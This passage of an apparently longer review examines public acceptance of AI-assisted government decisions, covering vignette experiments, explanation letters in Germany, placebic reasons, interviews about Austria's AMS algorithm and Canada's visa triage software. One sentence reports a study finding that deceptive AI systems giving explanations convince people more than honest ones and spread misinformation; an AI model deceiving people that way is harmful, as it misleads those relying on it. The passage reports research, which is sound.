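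The type of task explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people trusted algorithms and humans about equally with mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. In a study by Rosanne Nagtegaal, public employees thought automation was fairer for simple tasks and human decisions were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. Political content also seems to matter. According to *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, people find AI more suitable for less ideological decisions. They value AI, as they do human experts, more for its results than for representing citizens or running a fair process.

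High stakes, by contrast, do not reliably turn people against AI. In a Dutch-led study by Theo Araujo and colleagues, participants rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe, such as criminal charges, but not when they were minor, such as a parking fine. Stakes are separate from complexity. Losing housing benefit is serious for a tenant whether the reason is a disputed loan or a missing signature, but Nagtegaal's findings suggest that people would object more to a machine judging the loan than to one checking for the signature.

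Findings conflict most sharply between democracies and China. *Power in the Loop* examines China's Health Code, which combined an algorithm's risk assessment with intervention by officials to decide who had to quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic. When respondents considered cases in which they were confident that the system had classified them wrongly, they were less likely to call the quarantine reasonable if officials had taken part in the final decision than if a data model had made it alone. Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to consider full automation more legitimate, while Communist Party members leaned the other way.

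Presumably, people welcome a human in the loop if they expect that person to treat them well. Party members can hope that an official will make an exception for them, whereas members of a minority may fear one that goes against them. Something similar happens in democracies. In an American experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested their local force had few Black officers. The selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found suggests that this fear can be justified.

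But respondents in the Chinese study also judged a decision that they were sure was mistaken, while most participants elsewhere judged a procedure or a plan that looked sensible. Lünich and colleagues cite work by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin in which human mistakes damaged perceived legitimacy more than algorithmic ones did. If that holds generally, wrongly quarantined people in Germany might also resent an official more than a computer. To tell whether the country or the mistake explains the difference, researchers would have to present the same mistaken decision in both countries. Such comparisons are scarce, and research on how citizens see algorithmic fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies, as *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* notes.

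The wording of a study probably affects its results as much as the task or country does. In a representative German survey, only about 15 percent of people favoured using AI in political decisions. But when people in Germany were shown a specific plan for wind turbines with an authority in charge, they rated the arrangement with AI about as fair as the one without it. The general question leaves people to imagine the AI's role, and some may picture it governing in place of the chancellor. In the British experiment, texts about AI raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others, although the tasks stayed the same. Researchers also use the same name for different measures, which makes results harder to compare. The EU budget experiment measured throughput legitimacy with ratings of "fair, satisfactory and appropriate", which leave out whether anyone can see into the process or challenge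 it.

Some findings may also be out of date. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed the public in two waves, before and after chatbots became widely popular, with the same questions about decisions such as loans, hiring and the release of prisoners. People found it less acceptable in the second wave for AI to make these decisions. Both German experiments collected their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The difference in ratings between a human and a mixed arrangement may still hold even if the absolute ratings do not, but nobody can tell without repeating the experiments.

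### From ratings to behaviour

Random assignment lets these experiments identify causes more reliably than ordinary surveys or case studies. A city that introduces scoring software may change its staff, rules and letters in the same year, so a fall in complaints could have many causes. In a vignette, the researcher changes one sentence and can attribute a difference in responses to the mention of AI, as long as the versions differ in nothing else. That is harder to ensure than it sounds, as the citizens' council and the promised benefits show.

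A drawback of these experiments is that the decisions don't affect the participants, which can change how they respond. In surveys on wind power, about half of Germans generally accept wind farms on land, but only 35 percent accept one within 500 metres of their home. Most participants in the wind experiment were presumably judging turbines that would stand near somebody else. Similarly, a person with a secure job who imagines losing housing benefit may not react like a tenant who actually loses it.

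*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) addressed this problem more carefully. In its American study, 20 percent of participants were receiving welfare benefits. The study randomly assigned participants to imagine that they, or someone else in their city, were applying for a benefit. Over 36 rounds, they used a 100-point scale to choose between a public servant and an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. This design can compare people who live on benefits with people who only imagine doing so. It also makes participants weigh speed against wrongful rejections, as a benefits office must, whereas most vignettes present either a benefit or a worry. The "false consensus" in the title refers to the mistake of assuming that claimants want what everyone else wants. Because claimants are a minority, an average over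 the whole population would hide their view.

Another weakness is that participants encounter the systems only once. In the British experiment, they had to spend at least 30 seconds on each description, and half of them finished all three descriptions and the questions in under six and a half minutes. Such quick first impressions matter because many people will only ever read a headline about their city's software. But they are weak evidence of how a tenant would judge an office after dealing with it every year, learning how neighbours' claims went, and gradually coming to regard its reviews as routine or as harassment. An experiment with one sitting cannot show whether familiarity makes people less critical of a system, as Stone and Mittelstadt expect, or more critical, as Wuttke and colleagues expect.

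The last limitation is that most of these studies measure attitudes rather than compliance. Participants rate whether a process seems fair or say whether they accept a decision, but accepting it does not require them to repay money or give up an appeal. Even the Chinese study, which defines legitimacy by whether people would express discontent, relies on their judgment of whether a decision was reasonable.

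A benefits office could measure behaviour directly by counting appeals. Suppose it refuses 1,000 of the claims that its software selects in a year. It could send half of the tenants, chosen at random, a letter that begins with the official's review, and the other half a letter that begins with the software's selection. Both letters would contain the same facts, so neither would mislead. If 60 tenants in the first group appealed and 90 in the second, the emphasis on the official would have made people more willing to accept a refusal. Independent reviewers would then have to re-examine the claims of those who did not appeal to find out whether this was a good result. If they found more wrongful refusals among tenants whose letter began with the official, the emphasis on the official would have led some people to give up money they were owed.

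## Experiments on whether explanations raise acceptance

Many people assume that explaining a decision made with AI will make the public more willing to accept it. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue more specifically that justifying decisions can be enough to secure perceived legitimacy, while opening the whole process to the public may damage it.

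### Why reasons might work better than full disclosure

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht start with a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, in which an official types a claimant's details into a computer, waits, and announces, "Computer says no." If she then showed the claimant an inscrutable algorithm, she would have disclosed the process but still given no reason. They therefore distinguish transparency about the process from transparency about the rationale, which means telling people why the authority decided as it did and who is responsible.

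Full transparency would cover the source code, the training data, the programmers' choices and the debates in which officials set the system's goals. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht expect this to backfire. AI is so complex that officials need to ask many questions that could make them look stupid, and they may avoid asking them in public. Citizens may not find the part that matters among everything they receive, or may suspect that the published code is not the code in use. They may also be disappointed to see how muddled decision-making is.

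A short statement of reasons avoids these problems. Officials who know they must give one are likely to weigh the options more carefully before deciding. People who receive one can tell whom to hold responsible and may feel that the authority respects them, so they are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. Auditors and researchers could still examine the code.

Some of these arguments are about making better decisions, but others are only about how decisions look. If citizens lose confidence because they have seen a muddled process, they may be right. Hiding the muddle would then protect perceived legitimacy but reduce the publicity that Lazar requires.

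De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht also consider the objection that officials could invent respectable reasons after the event, which they call window-dressing. They reply that research on lobbyists in the European Union found that they have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. But lobbyists are trying to persuade officials who can argue back, while a benefits office writing to a tenant faces no such opponent.

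### Access to the algorithm and explanation of the result

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), an early test of the hypothesis, separated access to an algorithm from explanation of its decision. One experiment described a refused visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. The other described a suspicion of welfare fraud, which leaves them a lot. Explanation affected trust more than access did, though the effects were not robust across the two cases. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker.

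That last result matters for decisions that an official signs. A tenant who gets a clear explanation of the risk score may trust the official more, even though the explanation contains nothing about how the official read the bank statements.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the work in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* and found that explanation again raised trust, but that access mattered too. Transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. Li and Sun (2025), in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, compared access with accountability in two further experiments. Accountability had the stronger influence on trust in both the algorithm and the officials. This fits the original hypothesis, in which naming who is responsible is part of the rationale. It also suggests that some of what people want from an explanation is level 2 information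 about who decided and under what law, which has little to do with the software.

It is less certain that explaining the reasons for a decision works better than explaining the procedure. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In the first, 717 people received an explanation of the procedure, the reasons, both, or neither. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, but the type made little difference. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions for getting the outcome the person wanted. These instructions had a limited but real effect, according to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the same work.

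The evidence is similarly uncertain when no algorithm is involved. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,546 people on Dutch regulators of financial markets, education and health care. Transparency raised trust in only two of the three agencies, and giving the rationale had a stronger effect only for the education inspectorate.

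These studies support the claim that reasons can raise perceived legitimacy, but offer little support for the claim that openness about the process lowers it. Neither access nor a description of the procedure reduced trust in any of them. But reading a few sentences about procedure in a survey is very different from facing the mass of code, data and minutes that de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht warn about, so their prediction about full disclosure remains mostly untested.

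### Five letters about the same refusal

"Explanation" can mean anything from a stock phrase to a detailed account of someone's case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared several kinds in one large experiment. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student who was applying for a master's programme. Each participant then saw the authority's letters, with one of five levels of reasoning. In the daycare case, these were:

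1. No reason: the authority cannot offer a place.
2. An empty reason: the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations".
3. A general rule: allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres, so that children get care close to home when they need it.
4. The rule and a counterfactual: the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.
5. The rule and the cause: the centres she named have no places available.

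Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a letter without reasons.

| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
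|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case raised ratings the most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. With no reason, an empty reason or only a rule, people rated the automated decision more than 0.47 points lower than the human one. That gap shrank by more than half, to 0.17 when the letter gave the cause and 0.21 when it gave the counterfactual. The experiment did not include decisions shared between software and an official, so how much a specific reason would help there is a guess, though it helped both fully automated and fully human decisions.

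Across the three cases, people's ratings of the cause and the counterfactual did not differ reliably. In the daycare case, however, people rated the counterfactual clearly lower. The two letters describe almost the same fact, but the counterfactual may read as though the mother is to blame for being too choosy. A benefits office that wrote "if you had not moved home, we would not have reviewed your claim" might provoke the same reaction.

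*From Explaining to Engaging* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interactive explanations raise acceptance more than fixed ones, in a survey of 562 people about a child welfare decision that AI made without human intervention. Some people saw a fixed explanation, others could reorder the factors behind the decision, and others could have a question-and-answer session. Interactivity made no significant difference to perceived fairness or willingness to adopt the system. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

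If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 187 people saw each version. A study of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) but could easily miss a difference half that size. The result also doesn't show whether interactivity helps people use an explanation. Caputo's proposed chatbot could tell a refused claimant which evidence an appeal needs, which would be useful even if the claimant didn't think the refusal was any fairer.

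### Informing or reassuring

The only explanation in the German experiment's second letter was that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. Authorities are supposed to do that anyway, so this gave no reason for the particular refusal. It still raised acceptance almost half as much as the full reason did for human decisions, and about a quarter as much for automated ones. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, it worked about as well as the specific reasons and better than the general rule.

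Psychologists call such reasons "placebic", a term that goes back to a 1978 paper by Ellen Langer and colleagues. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises later experiments, which had mixed results. In one, real and placebic explanations raised the perceived trustworthiness of a system equally. In another, placebic explanations increased trust if people thought they came from a human, but not if they thought they came from a machine. In a third, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. The German letters only partly fit the last two results, since the empty reason made automated decisions seem fairer too.

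Perhaps people excuse a vague official because they assume the official had a reason, and give a machine less benefit of the doubt. That would explain why specific reasons added more to automated letters. It would also mean that an official's signature can substitute for an explanation, which would be convenient for an office whose officials approve recommendations without reading the files but dangerous for its claimants.

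A substantive explanation can also mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main finding in its title, and adds that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation. The German participants could not have noticed a false reason, because they had no way to check whether the daycare centres were really full. A letter that invented the shortage would presumably have earned the same rating. The reason raised perceived fairness because it was specific and plausible, whether or not it was true.

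Several studies suggest that explanations change how people feel about a system more than what they know about it. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic systems, including one in public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly increased people's willingness to delegate decisions to the systems. The increase came mainly from more favourable attitudes and less from changes in beliefs. Concerns about privacy persisted. The paper on the Dutch police experiments similarly suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

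Explanations can even reduce checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using an AI tool to plan nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but looked less at the shift plan they were deciding on. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were. Because the participants were using the tool themselves, the study is limited evidence of how citizens would judge a decision. But a tenant might likewise read the office's fluent summary of the bank statements without looking at the statements themselves.

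Explanations can still inform people. *Beyond Satisfaction* also reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people recruited online solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant. Those who received explanations they could act on did significantly better in later tests than those who received placebic ones. A test can therefore reveal a difference in learning that a question about trust might miss. Henning and Langenbach asked how understandable each decision was, and the answers correlated highly with perceived fairness. These answers do not show that people understood the decisions, because someone who feels that a decision is fair may also report that it makes sense.

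A better test would check whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose researchers write pairs of refusals, one sound and one containing a mistake that a careful reader could find. Without seeing reasons for the decision, 40 percent of readers accept each one. If reasons help readers judge the decision, acceptance might rise to 60 percent for the sound refusal and fall to 20 percent for the mistaken one. If reasons only reassure readers, acceptance might rise to 60 percent for both.

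An experiment with only sound refusals could not distinguish these possibilities. If an experiment used both sound and unsound refusals but reported only the average, it would show acceptance unchanged at 40 percent in the first case, and researchers might conclude that explanations do not work when they had worked as they should. A null result like the one for interactive explanations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the decision deserved acceptance.

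### Explanations compared with getting one's way

Another reason for caution is that people mostly want a particular result. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments that compared the effects of a fair procedure and a favourable outcome. In one scenario, a municipality decides whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Participants stated which result they preferred, then read who had made the decision and what it was. Across the experiments, getting the preferred result was by far the strongest influence on acceptance.

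Esaiasson and colleagues explain why a better procedure can raise acceptance only slightly even though people care about fairness. The procedure has to seem fairer, and that impression has to make people more willing to accept the decision. The total effect is the product of these two effects. For example, if a better letter raises perceived fairness by 1 point, and each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.3 points, the letter raises acceptance by only 0.3 points. A favourable outcome, by contrast, raises acceptance directly and also makes the procedure seem fairer.

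Giving a specific reason for automated decisions in Germany raised their perceived fairness by 1.22 points, but the effect on acceptance could be much smaller. Older research also often examined only one of the two steps. Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found that only 52 had experimentally varied the procedure, and only three of those had measured acceptance of the decision.

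Other experiments had similar results. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went in their favour. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) found that when a university allocated topics to students, perceptions depended on whether the outcome was favourable and not on whether a human or AI had decided. In the German wind power experiment, acceptance was linked far more strongly to prior support for wind power than to the decision-maker.

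*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that tested explanations and outcomes together. The study compared five kinds of explanation, including one that certified the results of an audit. The explanations generally improved understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable. People can therefore understand a decision better without approving of it more, which is appropriate if some well-explained decisions are bad.

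People can want a say in a decision because they want to get the outcome they prefer. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax. The tax went to one or more of ten organisations, chosen so that most participants would support some but not others. By default, the computer picked the recipient at random. Participants could pay to replace this with a system that gave them a say, and they were willing to pay more for systems that gave them more influence. They also evaded less tax when they had more influence.

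This is weaker support for input legitimacy than it appears, because most participants believed, correctly, that others would also choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go.

Engel also cites research finding that compliance with the law depends most on how people feel the administration or the courts have treated them. This need not conflict with the experiments on outcomes, because years of respectful treatment may make someone more law-abiding in general without making them accept the loss of their housing benefit. Esaiasson and colleagues also studied policies that affect many people at once, and they warn against generalising between these and decisions about individuals. But they add that many laboratory experiments resembling individual decisions have found that outcomes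 matter far more than procedures.

Explanations can still be useful despite the size of the outcome effect. An office cannot grant every claim, and for a refused tenant the relevant comparison is between a letter with reasons and one without. A small gain in acceptance may be all the office can lawfully achieve. But the office should not expect a better letter to make refused tenants as accepting of the decision as successful ones.

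### Accepting a collective defeat

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by showing people why others disagreed with them. Their 181 participants in the United States voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers. These were collective choices, unlike decisions about an individual's application or a tenant's benefit, where the person affected has not lost a vote.

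About half of the participants first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and views. About half explored a display of other people's positions and listened to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Some participants were assigned to do both. The decision then went against every participant.

The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and people's reported understanding of how it came about by 0.77. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by a smaller and less certain 0.34. People's support for the policies hardly changed, so they seem to have accepted the result without agreeing with it. The AI interview made people feel more heard, but it weakened the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing.

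The display raised trust in a decision whose outcome the researchers had fixed in advance. Fulay and colleagues simulated the results and, to make the display match them, selected sets of profiles in which most people disagreed with the participant. In follow-up interviews, some participants who had not seen the display called the process "rigged". Some who had seen it wondered whether the percentages were real, and one said that hearing their own recording had convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles did come from real people, but the suspicion about the result was correct.

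A city could use such a display honestly, for example to show residents why others want a higher or lower threshold for reviewing benefit claims. That threshold is a collective choice, and hearing from both an honest tenant under investigation and a taxpayer worried about errors might help people judge it. But residents would need a way to verify the votes, because the recordings could not show whether they were counted honestly.

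### What a rise in acceptance can prove

The experiments in which acceptance rose show that an authority can make refusals easier to accept without changing the result. The German letters suggest that it can do this while still giving claimants what they are owed, because the specific reason that the law usually requires earned the highest ratings overall. An office can tell tenants why it refused them and still keep their confidence, at least when the reason is good.

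Even an empty reason can raise acceptance, so a rise does not prove that people understood the explanation. It also does not prove that the explanation was true or the decision lawful. Establishing these things requires other evidence, such as a comprehension test, a comparison of the letter with the case file, and an independent review of the refusal.

A good explanation should sometimes lower acceptance. If the tenant's sister was repaying a loan and the rules do not count repayments as income, a letter listing the four transfers lets the tenant see the mistake and appeal. A letter that cites only the regulations may leave the tenant believing the office was right.

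## Interviews and observation of what people ask and understand

Ratings of acceptance do not measure what people understand, so some researchers have let people ask anything about a public AI system and then checked what they had understood. Others have read what applicants write to one another online. Most of these studies are small, but they show what people ask when researchers do not choose the questions.

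### What people ask before a vote

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025), in *Information that matters*, interviewed 24 people who knew little about AI. Twelve of them, mostly job counsellors and jobseekers, heard about the AMS algorithm, which a company built for Austria's employment service to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service never put it into live use and suspended it in 2021 after privacy objections. The other twelve heard about a wristband for elderly people that detects falls and records how the wearer sleeps, moves and eats. Most of these twelve were retired, but the group included two care workers and a doctor.

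All of them were told to imagine a small referendum on adopting the system. They could question the interviewer for 15 minutes, then for another 15 using a list of questions collected from people who develop and design AI. The interviewer answered from prepared facts and gave no opinions.

The two groups asked about different things. The wristband accounted for 30 of the 31 questions about operating a system, such as whether you can shower with it. The AMS algorithm accounted for 28 of the 31 questions about which facts a system considers, 13 of the 14 about how a system would affect relations between people, and most of the 18 about why anyone wanted to introduce a system. Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who see a high risk want to know the intention behind a system, while people who see a low risk ask how it operates.

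The role of risk is less certain than this suggests, because the two systems differ in many other ways. For example, only the wristband can get wet and needs charging. Schmude and colleagues think people asked about intentions largely because they associated the algorithm with the job agency. People also disagreed about whether the algorithm was low or high risk, so a better test would compare people who saw the same system's risk differently.

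People who see little risk don't necessarily want to understand the technology. When they asked how the wristband worked, they mostly meant what it could do and how to use it. The people who wanted to know the purpose of the AMS algorithm also wanted to know which facts it used. Technical questions were the largest category, with 187, but participants asked many of them only after receiving the list, so the count partly reflects the list's influence.

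*If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?* warns that focusing on explaining outputs risks neglecting data sources and the people involved. The interviews support this only in part. Participants asked 43 questions about data, again mostly after seeing the list, but only 4 about who was responsible for introducing the system.

Interviews on this scale are better for finding the kinds of questions people ask than for measuring how common each kind is. If one person in ten would ask a question, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 24 randomly chosen people will ask it. That chance falls to 72 percent for a question about a particular system, because only 12 people were interviewed about each. An earlier version of the study, *Information That Matters* (2024), cites research suggesting that 16 to 24 interviews are enough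 to find most themes. The participants were not a random sample, since most came from one job agency and one apartment complex in the same region.

### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is how well people think they understand something. Tested understanding is what they can do with the information, such as answer a factual question or work out what the system would decide. The 24 interviews measured only felt understanding, which was high from the start. Before asking any questions, only 4 people said they did not understand the system well. One 80-year-old attributed their high rating to how much AI was discussed in the media, which they watched on sleepless nights.

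Half an hour of answers did little to change how people rated their own understanding. Thirteen people gave the same rating as before, 4 gave a higher one, 6 gave a lower one, and one did not answer the second time. A jobseeker whose rating had dropped said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." This person had previously overestimated their understanding, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Felt understanding can therefore fall as knowledge grows, but how often this happens is unknown. Even if these people had been a random sample, 6 out of 23 would be compatible with a true share of people whose ratings fall anywhere from about 13 to 46 percent.

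To compare the two kinds of understanding, researchers have to test people as well as ask them. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) did both with 43 people, 12 working alone and 31 in eight groups. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about the AMS algorithm and could then consult 36 printed questions with answers. They had to work out whether an invented jobseeker, Harald, could change the data about him, which of three groups the system would put him in, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal.

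Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 before and after using the explanations. The ratings stayed the same for 20 people, rose for 12 and fell for 11. One person who rated it "good" both times explained that the second "good" was much better informed than the first. People seem to judge their understanding against how much they now know there is to understand, so their rating can stay the same even when they have learned something.

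The table shows how many of the 43 people fell into each combination of felt and tested understanding.

| Rating after the explanations | 0 to 2 tasks correct | 3 or 4 tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 14 | 13 |
| 1 to 3 | 11 | 5 |

More than half of the people who felt well informed got at most two of the four tasks right. Their self-ratings were still somewhat informative, since they averaged 2.7 correct answers and the others averaged 2.0. But five of them were colleagues who had worked out all four answers together, and without those five their average drops to about 2.4.

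Guessing also matters in such a short test. Two of the tasks had two possible answers and two had three, so a person who guessed every time would average 1.7 correct answers. The eight people in the two groups of jobseekers averaged 1.5, although they had the explanations in front of them. One jobseeker compared the language to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." A group of two job counsellors and a job trainer, who work in employment services, averaged only 1.3.

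People who worked alone did better than those in groups, averaging 3.2 correct answers against 2.2. They often calculated Harald's exact score, which none of the groups did. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people working alone could concentrate better. Education may also have helped, because 11 of the 12 people who worked alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups.

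Other research has also found that people do not always learn most from the explanations they like best. *Better Together?* cites a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones. In another study, by Cheng and colleagues, showing people how a model works inside improved their scores on tests of understanding but could make them feel they understood it less. A benefits office that chose between two letters by asking tenants which was clearer might pick the one they learned less from.

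### Leaving the understanding to somebody else

Some participants in the 24 interviews wanted to know what their families or the agency's staff thought of the system, rather than trying to understand everything themselves. The jobseeker who had realised how little the conversation had made clear asked the interviewer, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing. It can be a sensible way to share the work, as when a tenant asks a lawyer to read a contract, but it makes people dependent on whoever they ask. Others sensed that they were missing something but could not say what, so they could not ask about it. A few lost interest, including a jobseeker who thought the system served the agency's interests anyway.

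*Better Together?* shows how sharing the work in a group can succeed or fail. The five colleagues who got everything right knew each other and searched the explanations together. In a group of four volunteers from a civil society organisation, three switched from opposing the algorithm to supporting it, partly to reach agreement. One said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'." A public meeting about the benefits office's software could likewise produce a majority for a position that few people in the room believe in.

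Understanding is more useful if people can act on it. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts about how explanation relates to contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision. They distinguish descriptive from normative explanations, court proceedings from other channels, and challenges by individuals from challenges by groups. In the benefit case, one letter is unlikely to serve both a tenant and a tenants' association. A tenant who asks the office to look again at the four transfers needs a description of what the official did, while an association that wants a court to strike down the threshold of 0.60 needs the office's reasons for choosing it.

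Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors, who help people challenge decisions, to design and test an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors prioritised information about procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted short explanations that took account of how upsetting the information might be for a client. The explanations could help counsellors find grounds for a challenge and discuss them with the client, but human intervention remained crucial.

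Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied people seeking free land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People faced high barriers to contesting decisions, and intermediaries such as lawyers and NGO workers accompanied them through the process. An explanation too technical for a tenant might therefore still be useful if a counsellor can interpret it. But the tenant has to find a counsellor first, and the decision letter has to contain enough detail for the counsellor to use.

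### Canada's visa triage system

Visa applicants are often abroad and may have no such adviser, so many turn to each other. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what the Canadian government published about its visa software with what applicants wrote in online forums. The software sorts temporary resident visa applications from abroad by complexity and automatically approves eligibility for some of them. Only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis.

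One of the two documents the government published about the system is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian authorities must complete before they use such software. It contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers produce an impact level from 1 to 4. This system received level 2 (moderate), with "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Only nine of the risk questions require a long written answer. The document gives little detail about which facts the software uses or how the sorting affects an application. It mentions tests for bias, audit trails and logs of overrides, but notes that many of these materials are not public.

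The other document is a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The reviewers praised the model as transparent and recommended trying more complex ones as well, but the immigration department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. An ordinary person might be able to follow the model, yet applicants have no access to its rules.

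To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups specific to this visa, roughly 160 posts or about 5 percent of the total. These posts were about reasons for refusal, delays, and when and how to apply.

The paper's title comes from a post about a friend who needed a visa to change planes in Canada. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a stopover of about four hours, but the refusal letter cited the regulation and said the friend's finances were insufficient for the trip. The poster asked, "Is this not enough?" In such discussions, people advised one another to show that they owned property, get a letter from their employer, and avoid any hint that they hoped to immigrate.

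Applicants also tried to work out how long they would wait. One reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another reasoned that this was an average over all applications, so an ordinary visa should take half as long. A third had just received a decision after 270 days. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together. Researchers call people's own explanations of how a system works folk theories. These theories can be right, but the applicants could not check them. Das and colleagues add that folk theories are less helpful to people with unusual cases, and that trying to match guessed criteria may encourage misleading applications, which then require more checks.

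Das and colleagues identify three ways in which the published account and the applicants' experience failed to meet:

- **Knowledge.** The documents let reviewers inspect the system, while applicants had to guess what counted against them.
- **Place.** The documents describe one procedure for everyone, but applicants suspected that their nationality or the country they applied from made a difference. The assessment mentions testing for bias related to gender but does not say much about nationality.
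- **Time.** The assessment treats the effects as moderate and reversible. One woman wanted her parents with her when her baby was born in November, and a visa granted in December could not have reversed that loss.

The point about time damages the assessment most, because sorting can directly affect how long people wait. The software speeds up routine cases, so the main beneficiaries are applicants who already had the least to worry about.

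The point about knowledge is harder to blame on the software, because an officer decided that 1,500 dollars was too little without seeing the system's analysis. Publishing the whole decision tree might not have told the traveller how much money would have been enough. The letter lacked a specific reason from the officer, which is level 3, the reasons in one's own case. The posts come from people who chose to write on Reddit, where those with problems are probably overrepresented, and Das and colleagues treat the posts as personal accounts, not public opinion. No one showed these applicants the assessment, so the study doesn't show how much of it they would have understood.

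### Registers and published assessments

Unlike an impact assessment, which examines the risks of one system, a public register briefly describes many. A register can help the tenant only if it includes the scoring software. Canada's federal register opened in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found only about 5 percent of them in the national register. The United Kingdom requires central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that there were only 33 records in January 2025.

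The Dutch and British registers have grown since, so these counts don't show their current coverage. The Dutch count is still the most informative of the three because it compares the register with the systems in use. Without that comparison, 33 records could be nearly all the relevant tools or a small fraction, and even 400 entries could leave out the system that matters to a particular person.

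Coverage also doesn't show whether the people affected read the entries. In the posts that Das and colleagues quote, applicants rely on refusal letters, official waiting times and other people's cases. Some may have read the assessment without mentioning it, but it would not have answered their questions. It could still be useful to a journalist or a lawyer, and Das and colleagues used it to show that the government had overlooked the harm of waiting. To find out whether a register helps citizens, an authority could link to the entry in every decision letter, count how many people open it, and ask some of them a factual question about the system afterwards.

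### The questions and the levels of understanding

The table sorts questions from the 24 interviews and the Canadian forums by the level of understanding an answer would provide. Some questions are shortened.

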